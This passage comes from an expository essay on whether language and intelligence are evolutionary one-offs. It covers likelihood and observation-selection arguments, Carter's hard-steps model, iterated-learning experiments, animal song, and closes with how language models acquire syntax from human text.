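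All four explanations generally count in favour of contingency. A trait evolves reliably only if the right environment recurs and leads to the same trait each time, and under each explanation one of these conditions fails. But incumbency complicates the case of unique environments. After the first lineage has filled a niche, no later lineage meets the same conditions, so the first lineage's environment was unique in a sense. It became unique because the trait evolved, so the trait could still have been almost certain to appear once. A unique environment is therefore evidence for contingency only if it was already unusual before the trait evolved.

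Vermeij may also have been too reluctant to call traits unique. The events he examined are supposed to be "without parallels, analogs, or homologs in time and space". Homologs are similarities that two species inherited from a common ancestor. If humans split into two species, each one's language would have a homolog in the other's, but language would still have evolved only once. Analogs are features that do a similar job, and birdsong is an analog of language if that job is described broadly enough.

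To count as a one-off for the question of contingency, a trait needs only a single independent origin, under a stated description and within a stated range of histories. Many more traits than Vermeij's 23 meet this standard, including the platypus's bill and the elephant's trunk. Many are recent and belong to animals with a good fossil record and plenty of living relatives, so lost evidence is a weaker explanation for their apparent uniqueness than for that of sex or the genetic code. Vermeij's argument weakens the case for contingency in the remote past, where the records are poorest, but has much less force against one-offs like language.

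## How much can a single origin tell us about probability?

If neither lost evidence nor competition explains why language arose only once, it may simply have been improbable. One might try to estimate how improbable by counting species. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how the biologist Ernst Mayr did this for intelligence in a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr put the number of species on Earth at about 50 billion, and he thought the probability of intelligence like ours must be low because only humans had evolved it.

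The chance may be tiny for any one species, but it doesn't follow that it is tiny for the planet. If 50 billion species each had an independent 1 in 50 billion chance of evolving a trait, at least one would evolve it in about 63 percent of histories. Contingency of occurrence concerns this planet-wide probability, and we have only one history to estimate it from. We could count many traits within that history, or look at how long a single trait took to appear.

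### Counting unique and repeated traits

Both approaches use the law of likelihood, which holds that an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. For example, a wet street supports the hypothesis that it rained last night over the hypothesis that it didn't. The law only compares hypotheses, so we can't use it to work out how probable rain was to begin with.

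The philosopher T. Y. William Wong applies this law to contingency. Take a domain, such as life in South America, and list traits that evolved there. Let θ be the chance that the next trait on the list is unique in that domain. If θ is 0, every trait evolves repeatedly, and if θ is 1, none does. For a list of *n* traits, of which *x* are unique and *n* − *x* are convergent, the likelihood of θ is

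L(θ) = θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x)

Each unique trait multiplies the likelihood by θ, and each convergent one by 1 − θ. The likelihood is highest where its slope is zero, at θ = *x*/*n*, the share of unique traits on the list.

In Wong's invented example, researchers find 64 unique traits and 36 convergent ones, so the best-supported value is 0.64. Its advantage over a value of 0.5 is

L(0.64) / L(0.5) = (0.64/0.5)^64 × (0.36/0.5)^36 ≈ 53

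The list is therefore about 53 times more probable if θ is 0.64 than if unique and convergent traits are equally likely. For Vermeij's list of 23 supposedly unique innovations and 55 repeated ones, the same method gives a best value of 23/78, or about 0.29. That value makes his list roughly 860 times more probable than a value of 0.5 does. At face value, this is strong evidence that major innovations usually evolve more than once.

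The precision is misleading because the count depends on how finely we describe the traits. If we split ten of Vermeij's repeated innovations into four unique versions each, the list has 63 unique traits and 45 repeated ones, and the best value doubles to 0.58. Wong sensibly requires both kinds of trait to be described at the same level, but nobody has a scale for judging whether feathers, the genetic code and language meet that requirement.

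The formula also treats the traits as independent. Suppose Wong's 100 traits came in groups of four, with all the traits in a group unique or convergent for the same reason. The list would contain only 25 separate pieces of evidence, 16 of them unique. The best value would still be 0.64, but its advantage over 0.5 would drop from 53 to about 2.7. Human traits are especially likely to come in groups, since recursive syntax and open-ended culture may depend on one underlying ability.

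Vermeij's list is also not a random sample. He collected innovations that biologists had already discussed as unique or repeated, and biologists tend to discuss the striking ones. Adding 32 overlooked one-offs, such as the platypus's bill, would bring the best value to exactly 0.5. The formula also gives a trait with two origins the same weight as one with 49, and it doesn't account for how many chances a unique trait had to evolve again. Wong recognises this last point and compares Lenski's twelve flasks of bacteria with an imaginary experiment using 12,000. A single citrate-eating population would be much stronger evidence of contingency in the larger experiment.

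Even a perfect count would not show how likely language was to evolve, because θ describes a domain rather than any one trait in it. If the first bearer of each innovation prevented it from evolving again, θ would be 1 even if every innovation had been certain to appear. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, defines the contingency of a single outcome as its objective probability of evolving within a stated range of histories. Wong prefers this to definitions based on dependence on a particular past, because an outcome can depend on a past that was itself bound to happen. We want this probability for language, but we cannot get it from a list of other traits.

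### Too little time for a second origin

If a trait arises somewhere on Earth at a constant average rate, λ, and one origin doesn't affect the chance of another, the probability of no origin during a period of length *t* is e^(−λt). Nobody has measured λ for language, so the rates below are only illustrations.

Speakers who look for others 0.3 million years after language first arose, which is roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, will probably find none, however often language arises. The chance that no second origin has happened yet is 97 percent if language arises on average once every 10 million years, and 99.7 percent if it arises once every 100 million years. The absence of other speakers therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.03. If language is 2 million years old, the chances are 82 and 98 percent, and the factor is still only 1.2.

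Because language is so recent, its uniqueness is weak evidence that it was improbable. A single origin can be much better evidence for an older trait. If a trait first arose 150 million years ago, the chance of no second origin since then is about 22 percent at the lower rate and 3 in 10 million at the higher one.

Finding a second origin would be far more informative. The chance of another origin within 300,000 years is about 3 in 1,000 if language arises once per 100 million years, and about 3 in a million if it arises once per 100 billion years. A second origin would therefore favour the higher rate by a factor of 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about multicellular life, which is thought to have evolved more than 40 times and so can't be extraordinarily rare.

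### The long wait for the first speakers

The time before language first evolved is better evidence of its probability than the time since. Vertebrates have lived on land for more than 300 million years, and for nearly all of that time, as far as anyone knows, none of them had language. If language evolved at a high rate, such a long period without it would be very improbable.

But we must also allow for an observation selection effect, since only histories that produced observers can be observed. Even if language appears on only one planet in a trillion, the speakers on that planet will find that it appeared there, and that it did so before the planet became uninhabitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that the brightening Sun will end complex life on Earth in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

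Let *W* be the wait before the first origin and τ the whole period in which it could have happened. For an illustration, take *W* as 300 million years and τ as 1,300 million. If we count only histories in which language appears in time, the probability density of the wait is

λe^(−λW) / (1 − e^(−λτ))

The numerator combines the chance of a long wait without language with the rate at which language then appears. The denominator is the chance that language appears within the available time. A density must be multiplied by a short interval to give the chance that the wait would end within that interval. The densities in the table are per million years.

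| Average time between origins | Chance that language appears in time | Density, all histories | Density, only histories with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | almost 100% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 million years | almost 100% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 million years | 73% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100,000 million years | 1.3% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion million years | 0.0001% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

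The wait is strong evidence against the highest rate, under which it is about 50 billion times less probable than under a rate of one origin per 100 million years. But the last column hardly changes between the three lowest rates, because a very rare event that does happen within a fixed period is almost equally likely to happen at any time in that period. The density is therefore close to 1/τ, however rare the event is.

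As a result, our conclusions about extreme rarity come almost entirely from our assumptions. If we start by giving equal weight to every tenfold range of average intervals, from 10 million years up to a trillion, about 18 percent of the weight is on rates so low that language had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in time. Taking account of the 300-million-year wait raises this to 19 percent. If we extend the range to a billion billion years, the figure is 63 percent before we account for the wait and 65 percent after.

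### Is our existence evidence?

Some writers have argued that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how this kind of bias affects that argument. It points out that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Whether our existence is still some evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason from their own existence.

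A coin toss shows how the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions disagree. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random observer. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, which cancels the evidence from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

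Self-sampling among speakers gives the last column of the table, in which the evidence barely tests extreme rarity. Self-indication also weights each rate by the chance that speakers appear, which cancels the denominator and gives the second-to-last column, for all histories. In that column, a rate of one origin per 100,000 million years is about 74 times less well supported than one per 1,000 million years, and lower rates have even less support.

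If we accept self-indication, we should conclude that language was reasonably likely, but the assumption has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that it would outweigh evidence that made extremely hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable than the alternative. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that it would also make us practically certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is enormous or infinite. These are good reasons not to rely on self-indication, but it remains a serious position, and anyone who says our existence is no evidence at all has to reject it.

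The selection effect also applies only to traits that observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans don't need. If we thought it equally likely that 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers have echolocating animals, finding some on Earth would make the second hypothesis 100 times as probable as the first. Tool use in crows and parrots is similarly informative because we would exist even if no birds used tools.

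Shared ancestry limits even this evidence, as it does for vocal learning. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, already had a simple nervous system. If the evolution of that nervous system was improbable, the separate origins of intelligence in the two lineages would not reveal it.

It is less clear that observers need recursive syntax. If an animal could wonder about its origins without syntax, some histories would have observers but no syntax. Our having syntax would then be modest evidence that it isn't extremely rare among observers. The last column of the table assumes that all observers have syntax.

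### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983, Brandon Carter used similar reasoning to argue that intelligent life is rare. He noticed that evolution took about as long to produce humans as the time it had available. Biological evolution and the burning of the Sun are different processes, so he saw no reason why the typical time needed for intelligence to evolve should be close to the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it probably takes much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets like ours would then never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would usually do so fairly late.

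Carter suggested that evolution had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the available time. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^n. On planets where evolution succeeds, an average of τ/(*n* + 1) remains after the last step, where τ is the length of the habitable period. If that period is 5.2 billion years and 1 billion remain, there were about four steps. Carter first proposed only one or two because he thought that life on Earth had several billion more years.

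Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson to show why the timing of these steps reveals so little about how hard each one was. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks' average opening times range from 0.01 to 100 hours. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the easy locks take them about as long as expected, but the hard ones each take about the same fraction of an hour. This would be true even of a lock that takes a million years on average.

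The hard-steps model limits how much extreme luck recent human evolution could have involved. Hard steps should be spread over the whole period, so two are unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Recursive combination, the urge to share meanings and accurate copying therefore probably weren't three separate hard steps in the human line. They could still have been moderately difficult, or have formed one improbable combination.

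This limit assumes that completed steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to include disasters that undo a step, such as by wiping out the lineage that achieved it. A history then succeeds only if the later steps come before the next disaster, so successful histories tend to be quick. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this would make Carter's model underestimate the number of hard steps, though they expect the effect to be small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

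Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation of how common intelligent life should be. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence, which they link to language. They gave equal initial weight to every order of magnitude, up to 10 billion billion years, for the average time each transition takes. With all four transitions, 18 percent of the initial weight was on times short enough to give intelligent life more than a 1 percent chance of evolving within Earth's habitable lifetime. That share fell to 0.03 percent after they took account of when the transitions happened.

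The dates partly support this result, since four long waits rule out many fast rates. But the weight on slow rates comes from the starting assumptions, as in the language example. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how low the upper limit would need to be to change the result. In a version with three transitions, the limit would have to be about 40 billion years to put even 10 percent of the final weight on rates that gave intelligent life more than a 10 percent chance. They consider a limit that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

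The result is also weak evidence about language in particular. The last of the four waits starts with sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago, so it includes the evolution of animals, backbones and large brains. A low rate for this whole period doesn't show which part was difficult, and language may have been the easiest.

### What if the chances changed?

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues argue that the late rise of oxygen is one such reason. An evolutionary step can't happen until the environment permits it, and complex cells probably needed oxygen that the atmosphere lacked for the first half of Earth's history. Even open fires require almost 90 percent of today's oxygen level, so an earlier animal couldn't have smelted metal, even if it was intelligent enough. If conditions like these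 set the timing of our arrival, we don't need improbable steps to explain it.

Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their explanation removes Carter's main reason for thinking that intelligence is rare, but doesn't show that it is common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea by assuming that land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence couldn't evolve before land vertebrates did. Fast rates then became much more plausible, but over 60 percent of the final weight was still on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance.

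For language, the important conditions are probably biological, such as a large brain in a social animal, and there may have been no such animal for much of the 300 million years in the illustration. Suppose that suitable animals appeared only 20 million years ago, so *W* is 20 and τ is 1,020. The density is now 0.014 for one origin per 10 million years, 0.008 for one per 100 million, 0.0015 for one per 1,000 million and 0.001 for one per 100,000 million. The highest rate, which the longer wait ruled out, is now the best supported of the four, but its density is only 14 times that of the lowest rate.

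The answer therefore depends heavily on the start date, which is easy to choose with hindsight. If we start 6 million years ago, with the first hominins, a single origin is 55 times as likely at a rate of one per 10 million years as at one per 100,000 million. But we chose hominins because language evolved among them. Whales or elephants may have looked just as promising at the time. Starting with hominins also ignores how likely it was that upright, tool-using apes would evolve at all.

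## Would another species' language or culture have taken a different form?

Even if language evolves on only one planet in a million, it could have much the same structure wherever it appears, just as every marble that lands in Beatty's bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

No other species speaks, but researchers can watch new communication systems develop among people who lack one, in laboratory games, and among animals that learn their signals. If similar structures keep appearing from different starting points, the structure of language is less likely to be a historical accident.

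### A new language in Nicaragua

In the mid-1980s, deaf people in Nicaragua who had each relied on homesign came together for the first time, and their gestures developed into a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Linguists have since compared homesigners, the first cohort of signers, and the later cohorts who learned from the first.

Homesign already had a consistent order, but Arnon and colleagues describe features that appeared only later. For instance, the second cohort often used positions in space to show that several signs referred to the same thing, which the first cohort rarely did.

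Signers also changed how they described movement. To describe a ball bouncing down a hill, early signers typically showed the bouncing and the descent in a single gesture, much as the ball moves. Later cohorts typically used one sign for the bouncing and another for the descent, although the change is less clear in some analyses. Separate signs are less lifelike but more useful, because a signer can also combine "down" with rolling or sliding.

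Similarly, hearing adults who have to communicate without speech prefer to show both parts of the movement at once, even if their spoken language separates them. As new people learn these gestures and pass them on, the two parts gradually become separate gestures. This suggests that people don't simply copy the separation from the languages around them.

The Nicaraguan case shows that much of language's structure doesn't depend on an unbroken tradition. If every language vanished tomorrow, people would probably soon develop new ones with ordered, recombinable signs. But everyone in these studies had a human brain, human hands and a human childhood, so the evidence covers replays of evolution that start from modern humans, not from the first mammals.

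### Passing on an alien language

In iterated learning, each person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way. Kirby, Cornish and Smith used this process in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008) to see whether a language could acquire structure without anyone designing it. Participants learned what they were told was an alien language, with a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a triangle, square or circle in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways.

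The first words were random strings of syllables. Each participant studied about half of the 27 pictures with their words and then named all of them. Their answers, including guesses for pictures they had never seen, became the language for the next participant. The experimenters ran four chains of ten people. Nobody guessed that the language came from another participant, and many didn't realise that some of the test pictures were new.

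Copying errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.75 between the first and last generations. Some later participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, including the half they had not studied. They could do this because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. In one, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything spiralling, while the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. This language was easy to learn but nearly useless for telling the pictures apart.

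In a second experiment, if a participant used one word for several pictures, the next participant's training included only one of those pictures. This removed the advantage of ambiguous words, much as the need to be understood does in real life. The final languages had between 12 and 23 words, and errors still fell by 0.43. In one chain, every word came to have three parts, for colour, shape and motion, except the word for a bouncing red circle. The language had become compositional even though each participant was only trying to copy it.

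This result is to be expected, because a compositional language gives learners less to memorise. A language with an unrelated word for each picture has 27 words to learn, while one with separate parts for colour, shape and motion has only nine parts. With four features and ten options for each, a learner would need 10,000 unrelated words but only 40 parts. Any learner that has much to express but hears only a fraction of the possible messages needs a pattern to fill the gaps. This applies to whales or aliens as much as to people, so compositionality is probably the least contingent part of the form of language.

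It still depends on conditions such as the number of messages, since a species with only a dozen could memorise them. The participants were also adults who already spoke a language made of parts, so they may have brought the habit with them.

The details are much less predictable. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (Claidière, Smith and colleagues, 2014) points out that one chain might put shape before colour and another colour before shape. Both orders work equally well, and which one a chain adopts depends on what earlier participants happened to do. Whether the form of language is contingent therefore depends on how finely we describe it, and the same is true of whether a trait is unique.

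Claidière and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 15 baboons. Each baboon saw a grid of 16 squares, four of which were red for less than half a second. It then earned food if it touched at least three of those four. Its responses to 50 grids, including its mistakes, became the patterns for the next baboon. The researchers analysed 12 generations in each of six chains.

Patterns in which all four squares touch, like the pieces in Tetris, make up only 6.2 percent of the possibilities. The odds of a baboon producing one rose by about 21 percent per generation, and the odds of a successful copy rose by 16 percent. Different chains developed different sets of shapes. Repeated copying can therefore produce structure without human brains or any wish to communicate. But the baboons were copying meaningless shapes to get food from a machine.

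### Songs that return to normal

Learned birdsong is a better model of a natural tradition. Zebra finches raised without hearing adult song sing drawn-out or stuttering syllables in an irregular rhythm. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) compared the songs of 17 such birds with those of 52 normal ones. They then housed 13 young males, one at a time, with a singer raised without adult song as the only tutor. Some of these pupils later became tutors, and eight more birds learned in later generations.

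The pupils copied nearly all their tutors' syllables but changed them in the same kinds of ways. They accurately reproduced the length of syllables up to about 230 milliseconds and shortened longer ones. One tutor's 367-millisecond syllable lasted 243 milliseconds in his pupil's song. If one syllable dominated a tutor's song, pupils reduced its share to 20 to 30 percent.

The researchers summarised features such as changes in pitch in a single score, which averaged 1.3 for isolated birds and −0.4 for normal ones. First-generation pupils averaged 0.3, closing about 59 percent of the gap, and later pupils averaged 0.03, closing about 75 percent. Later pupils still differed from normal birds on another measure, how long a sound stays steady.

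Copying errors explain the return to normal if they consistently shift the song in that direction. Suppose that each pupil keeps a share *c* of its tutor's difference from normal song. After *n* generations, *c*^*n* of the original difference remains. If *c* is one half, a sixteenth is left after four generations, however strange the first song was. If *c* is 1, copying doesn't bring the song closer to normal on average, and random errors will make it drift indefinitely.

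However, the song that returns is the normal song of zebra finches. Other songbirds have quite different songs, although they and zebra finches inherited song learning from a common ancestor. The experiment therefore suggests that we can predict a song's form much better if we know which species is learning it than if we know only that the species learns its songs. If several species had language, the languages of each might likewise tend towards a norm specific to that species.

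Local traditions can also be lost for good. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes a zoo population of regent honeyeaters, an Australian bird, in which only two males, both from the wild, sang the typical song of wild birds in the Blue Mountains. The zoo-bred birds had not rediscovered this song on their own, but after the zoo refined its tutoring programme, 32 males sang it, 42 percent of those there. Similarly, if the emergence of Nicaraguan Sign Language were repeated, the result would presumably be another sign language with different signs.

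### Word-like patterns in whale song

In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank. If the most common word in a book occurs 1,000 times, the second should occur about 500 times and the tenth about 100 times. This pattern might reflect what people want to talk about.

Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, looked for that structure in a task without meanings. Participants watched 12 coloured lights flash in order and tried to repeat the sequence. They were arranged in six chains of ten people. The first person in each chain copied 60 random sequences, and each person's attempts became the sequences the next person had to copy.

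The researchers looked for word-like parts using a cue that helps infants pick out words in speech. In "pretty baby", the syllable "pre" strongly limits what can come next, but almost anything can follow "pretty". A sudden drop in predictability therefore suggests a boundary. Over generations, the sequences became easier to copy and began to contain recurring chunks, whose frequencies moved closer to Zipf's law. Learning alone can apparently produce both patterns.

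Humpback whales pass on their songs too. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* reports that all the singers in a population share a song, which changes during a season and from year to year. In 2025 Inbal Arnon, Ellen Garland and colleagues applied the infant-inspired method to eight years of humpback recordings. They found recurring chunks whose frequencies followed the same kind of distribution as word frequencies. Whales and humans almost certainly evolved vocal learning separately, so the similarity suggests that learned sequences tend to take this form in any species.

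*Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (Youngblood, 2024) found the same distribution in a songbird. The songs also followed two other regularities of language: common elements tend to be shorter, and longer sequences tend to have shorter parts. Youngblood warns that such results can depend on how finely researchers sort the sounds into types, so he tested three levels of sorting.

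On its own, Zipf's law is weak evidence of anything like language. The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing also roughly follows it, if each space counts as the end of a word. The laboratory chains are more informative, because their patterns strengthened from one generation to the next. But nobody has shown that the chunks of whale song have meanings, or that whales combine them to say something new, so these animals provide evidence about the form of learned sequences but not of syntax.

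### What a different mind might change

Human languages vary a great deal, although their speakers have much the same brains. In Matthew Dryer's survey of nearly 1,400 languages, about 41 percent usually put the subject first, then the object, then the verb, as Japanese does. Another 35 percent put the verb in the middle, as English does. All six possible orders occur, but fewer than 3 percent of the languages put the object before the subject. A language can evidently function with any of these orders, so communication doesn't require the ones humans prefer.

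Linguists disagree about how much of this variation is historical accident. In 2011 Michael Dunn and colleagues compared four large language families and found that most links between word-order features held in some families but not others, as one would expect if each family's history shaped its grammar. In 2025 Annemarie Verkerk and colleagues tested 191 proposed universals on a far larger set of languages, allowing for shared ancestry and contact between neighbours, and found good statistical support for about a third. Some grammatical patterns therefore recur for reasons other than history, but many of the proposed ones do not.

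Even a genuine universal of human language might be absent from another species' language. Arnon and colleagues describe models in which cultural transmission amplifies weak biases until they affect a population as much as strong constraints would. In an invented example, a community that puts objects before verbs has a 1 percent chance per generation of switching to the opposite order, and one with the opposite order has a 9 percent chance of switching back. In the long run, the share that puts objects first is

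0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90 percent

whatever order each community started with. In a species with these two chances reversed, 90 percent of communities would put verbs first. In both species, a generation keeps its parents' order at least 91 percent of the time, so their brains need not differ much. Near-universal agreement among humans could thus come from a slight bias that another speaking species would lack.

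Memory is a likely source of such biases. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017), people tried to recall meaningless sequences, and what each person recalled became the training for the next. The sequences came to share reusable pieces, which the researchers attribute to humans remembering in chunks. A species that could easily store long sequences whole would have less need for short pieces, and might easily follow the deeply nested clauses that confuse us.

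Every brain has limited memory, however, not only the human one. The marine mammal review describes phrases in humpback song with similar beginnings and endings, somewhat like rhymes. These are more common in songs with more themes, though not in longer songs, which suggests they help whales remember the material, as rhyme helps people recite long poems. Reusable parts are probably a common solution to limited memory, but their size and arrangement may depend on the species.

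Bodies and social life also affect the form a language takes. A speaker can make only one speech sound at a time, so spoken language has to put most of its parts in sequence. An animal that signalled with patterns on its skin could display many parts at once and might have little use for word order. Japanese has verb forms that show respect for the listener, which would be pointless in a species without social rank. These examples are speculative, but they suggest that another species' language would probably have recombinable parts and quite possibly a grammar that we would find very strange.

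### Would anything like us have evolved anyway?

Most writers on one-off cognitive traits have focused more on whether the traits would appear again than on what form they would take. Gould's argument covers both. According to Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton in *Convergent minds*, he was mainly thinking of animal bodies, and held that the ones we see are a small fraction of the designs that would have worked equally well, which makes their form contingent. His point about *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of the vertebrates, concerns whether a trait appears at all. But neither claim shows that minds are contingent unless a complex mind needs a vertebrate body, and octopuses are a reason to doubt that.

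Conway Morris defends the opposite view in his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, which Rolston (2005) reviews in *Inevitable Humans*. Conway Morris argues that something much like us would have appeared sooner or later, because all the main properties of humans have evolved in other lineages and the Earth will support life for another billion years. He calls language "an evolutionary inevitability" and thinks that dolphins and bonobos are close to it. He also argues that other suitable planets, though very rare, should have animals much like mammals, some of them much like apes.

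The first premise is doubtful, because nobody has found unbounded recursive syntax in another species. Even if every human property had evolved elsewhere, the combination could still be extremely rare. The claim about form relies on cases such as the marsupials that resemble moles and cats. Those animals inherited a mammal's body, so they are poor evidence of what would evolve on another planet.

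Rolston adds that evolution often changes direction when an old part acquires a new use. For example, pressure-sensing cells in fish became part of the ear, and hearing later became part of language. He doubts that anything in early life made such changes inevitable. He also cites the origins of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and of plastids as single events that transformed life. The plastid example is weaker now that biologists accept that plastids also originated separately in *Paulinella*, but mitochondria still have only one known origin.

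The philosopher Rachell Powell agrees with Conway Morris about minds in general and with Gould about human culture. She defends this position in her book *Contingency and Convergence*, and discusses some of its premises in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. The argument has four main steps:

1. No trait is an advantage everywhere. Intelligence helps in some environments, while in others an animal does better by simply grazing. The theory of natural selection therefore can't tell us by itself which traits will evolve.
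2. We need to look for repeated evolution, one trait at a time. Powell calls it a "bundling fallacy" to assume that traits found together on Earth, such as walking upright and intelligence, would go together elsewhere.
3. Eyes that form images, and brains that use them to recognise objects and guide action, evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Complex minds are therefore likely to evolve on other planets with animal life.
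4. The abilities behind cumulative culture have no such record of repetition. They are therefore contingent and probably very rare.

Steps three and four concern contingency of occurrence, so they don't show what form another species' culture would take. The third step is fairly strong because the animals are so distantly related, although they inherited some of the same genes, and perhaps a simple nervous system, from a common ancestor. The fourth is weaker. Homing pigeons meet the core criteria for cumulative culture, so the argument has to be about open-ended culture. That arose only once, and recently, which is little evidence of how probable it was.

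One critic has argued in print that Powell ignores contrary evidence and other plausible readings of the history of life at several key points, and so shows at most how humanlike abilities could be common in the universe, not that they are. The critic also accuses her of judging all other life by human standards. The second charge is partly fair, because anyone who starts with a list of human abilities and crosses off those that other animals share will be left with only the uniquely human ones. But a focus on humans doesn't change how many times eyes and complex brains evolved.

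The biologist Anna Dornhaus reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*. She expects problem-solving to be common wherever there is life, because learning, navigation and tool use have evolved in many lineages and biologists can often explain why. But she expects the precise form of these abilities to vary, because animals evolve a particular skill only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, whereas those in open water, which has no reliable landmarks, are not. Reed warblers can pick out a cuckoo's egg that looks almost exactly like their own, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. Dornhaus's argument implies that the form problem-solving takes is contingent on a species' way of life.

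She thinks humanlike intelligence is improbable, partly because it evolved only once among perhaps 10 million species and appeared very late. These reasons have the same weaknesses as Mayr's count of species and Carter's argument from timing. Her more original reason is that the usual explanations don't show why only humans evolved it. Many mammals lived on the African savannah, and many primates live in groups, but no others developed similar intelligence.

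Dornhaus therefore favours the hypothesis that the human brain is a product of sexual selection, like a peacock's tail. If animals prefer mates with a certain trait, it can grow far beyond what survival requires. This would explain why the brain expanded quickly in one lineage without an obvious increase in population size. But she reaches this hypothesis largely by ruling out others, and language has practical uses that a peacock's tail lacks. Extravagant displays have evolved many times, so if she is right, some exaggerated trait was almost bound to appear wherever animals choose their mates, and it was luck that in our ancestors the trait was intelligence.

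## Have AI systems acquired syntax independently of humans?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write long grammatical sentences on almost any subject. No animal except humans does anything similar. If the models had developed this ability without human help, syntax would have originated twice.

Language models are good evidence that machinery quite unlike a human brain can acquire human syntax. They don't show whether syntax would have arisen if humans had never existed, because they learn it from text that people wrote, much as the zoo-bred honeyeaters learned the wild song from tutors.

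Artificial neural networks aren't entirely independent of biology either. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) trace them back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled their formal neuron on real nerve cells. The formal neuron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Solé and Seoane attribute the similarities between brains and artificial networks partly to convergence and partly to borrowing from biology.

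### How a model learns from text

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Its developers split a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody labels the nouns or marks the clauses in this text. Given a stretch of it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that really came next slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection.

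Researchers measure success with surprisal, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to a token. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

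Predicting words well sometimes requires grammar. After "The keys that the man holds", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is", although "man" is the nearer noun. A model that only tracked neighbouring words would often get this wrong.

Earlier networks did rely on such shortcuts. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will swim", the correct question is "Will the dog that can bark swim?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. The networks learned a rule based on linear order, roughly equivalent to moving the first auxiliary verb. Futrell and Mahowald report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the hierarchical rule. Researchers have also found traces of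 sentence structure inside language models, and have changed a model's output by altering those internal states. This is better evidence than fluent text because it bears on how the model produces its answers.

### Can language models handle nested sentences?

The early results were poor. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (2023) describes research in which models scored below chance when related words were far apart. The researchers concluded that the models' syntax was much less robust than people's. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that models had similar trouble with nested agreement, in which each of several nouns has to match its own verb.

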